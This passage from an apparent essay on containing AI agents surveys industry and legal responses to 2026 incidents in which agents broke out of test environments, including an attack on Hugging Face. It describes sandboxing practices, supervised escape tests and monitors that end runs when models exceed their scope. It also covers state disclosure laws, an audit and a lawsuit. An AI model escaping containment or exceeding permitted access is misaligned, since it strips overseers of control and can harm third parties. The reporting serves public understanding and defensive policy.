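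The commercial pressure is greatest for finished products, because customers pay for agents that can do things. A sealed version of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, or of Meta's rival agent, Muse, would be almost worthless to them. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a customer connects, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

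Yudkowsky and Soares say that, whether or not developers could keep an AI in a box, they "won't". This is clearly true of products but less accurate about testing, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened isolation despite some drawbacks. Even so, a model is contained only temporarily if it goes straight from a well-isolated test into a product with access to email and bank cards. Yudkowsky and Soares could also point out that the companies acted after break-ins from which everybody could recover, and that a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt.

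Some people in the industry want containment to come first, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and made containment the central theme of his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer to how people would contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He proposed building systems with limited autonomy for particular purposes, such as medicine. In January 2026 he argued publicly that the industry was confusing containment with alignment, and that containment had to come first because people cannot steer something they do not control.

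Suleyman uses "containment" to mean keeping a system within limits that people can enforce, so a contained system need not be sealed off and could serve millions of customers. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the problem is unsolved, but thinks a company can keep building if it accepts limits on what it builds. His position shows that a senior executive can argue for restraint in public, but it is weaker evidence that a company would maintain that restraint while competitors sold less restricted agents.

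### What companies and laws now require

The most specific rules on isolation come from the companies. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of practices, and says it follows them too:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and the testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
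- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not touch. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", which had turned out to be false.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

Some tests may still use the internet, with extra precautions. The practices don't apply to customers who use the ordinary products.

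OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by its models to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It assumes that an attack could compromise any single machine or service. Staff must pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the decision of 27 June would have required positive evidence that nothing was wrong. But OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can change them.

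The new state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally, but the law doesn't prescribe an enclosure. It also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins of 2026 may not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

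At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had called for more, including federal testing standards and containment requirements, arguing that configuration errors are unacceptable when so much is at stake.

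Courts may change the incentives sooner. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If developers have to pay for the damage their escaped agents do, isolating those agents will look cheaper.

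An outside audit is limited by what the auditor may investigate. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and worked under an agreement that let the company redact non-public information. Their remit covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. METR's proposal concentrates on the models' motives and how training produced them. Someone would also have to inspect the enclosure, where a simple test of the connection would have caught the contractor's error.
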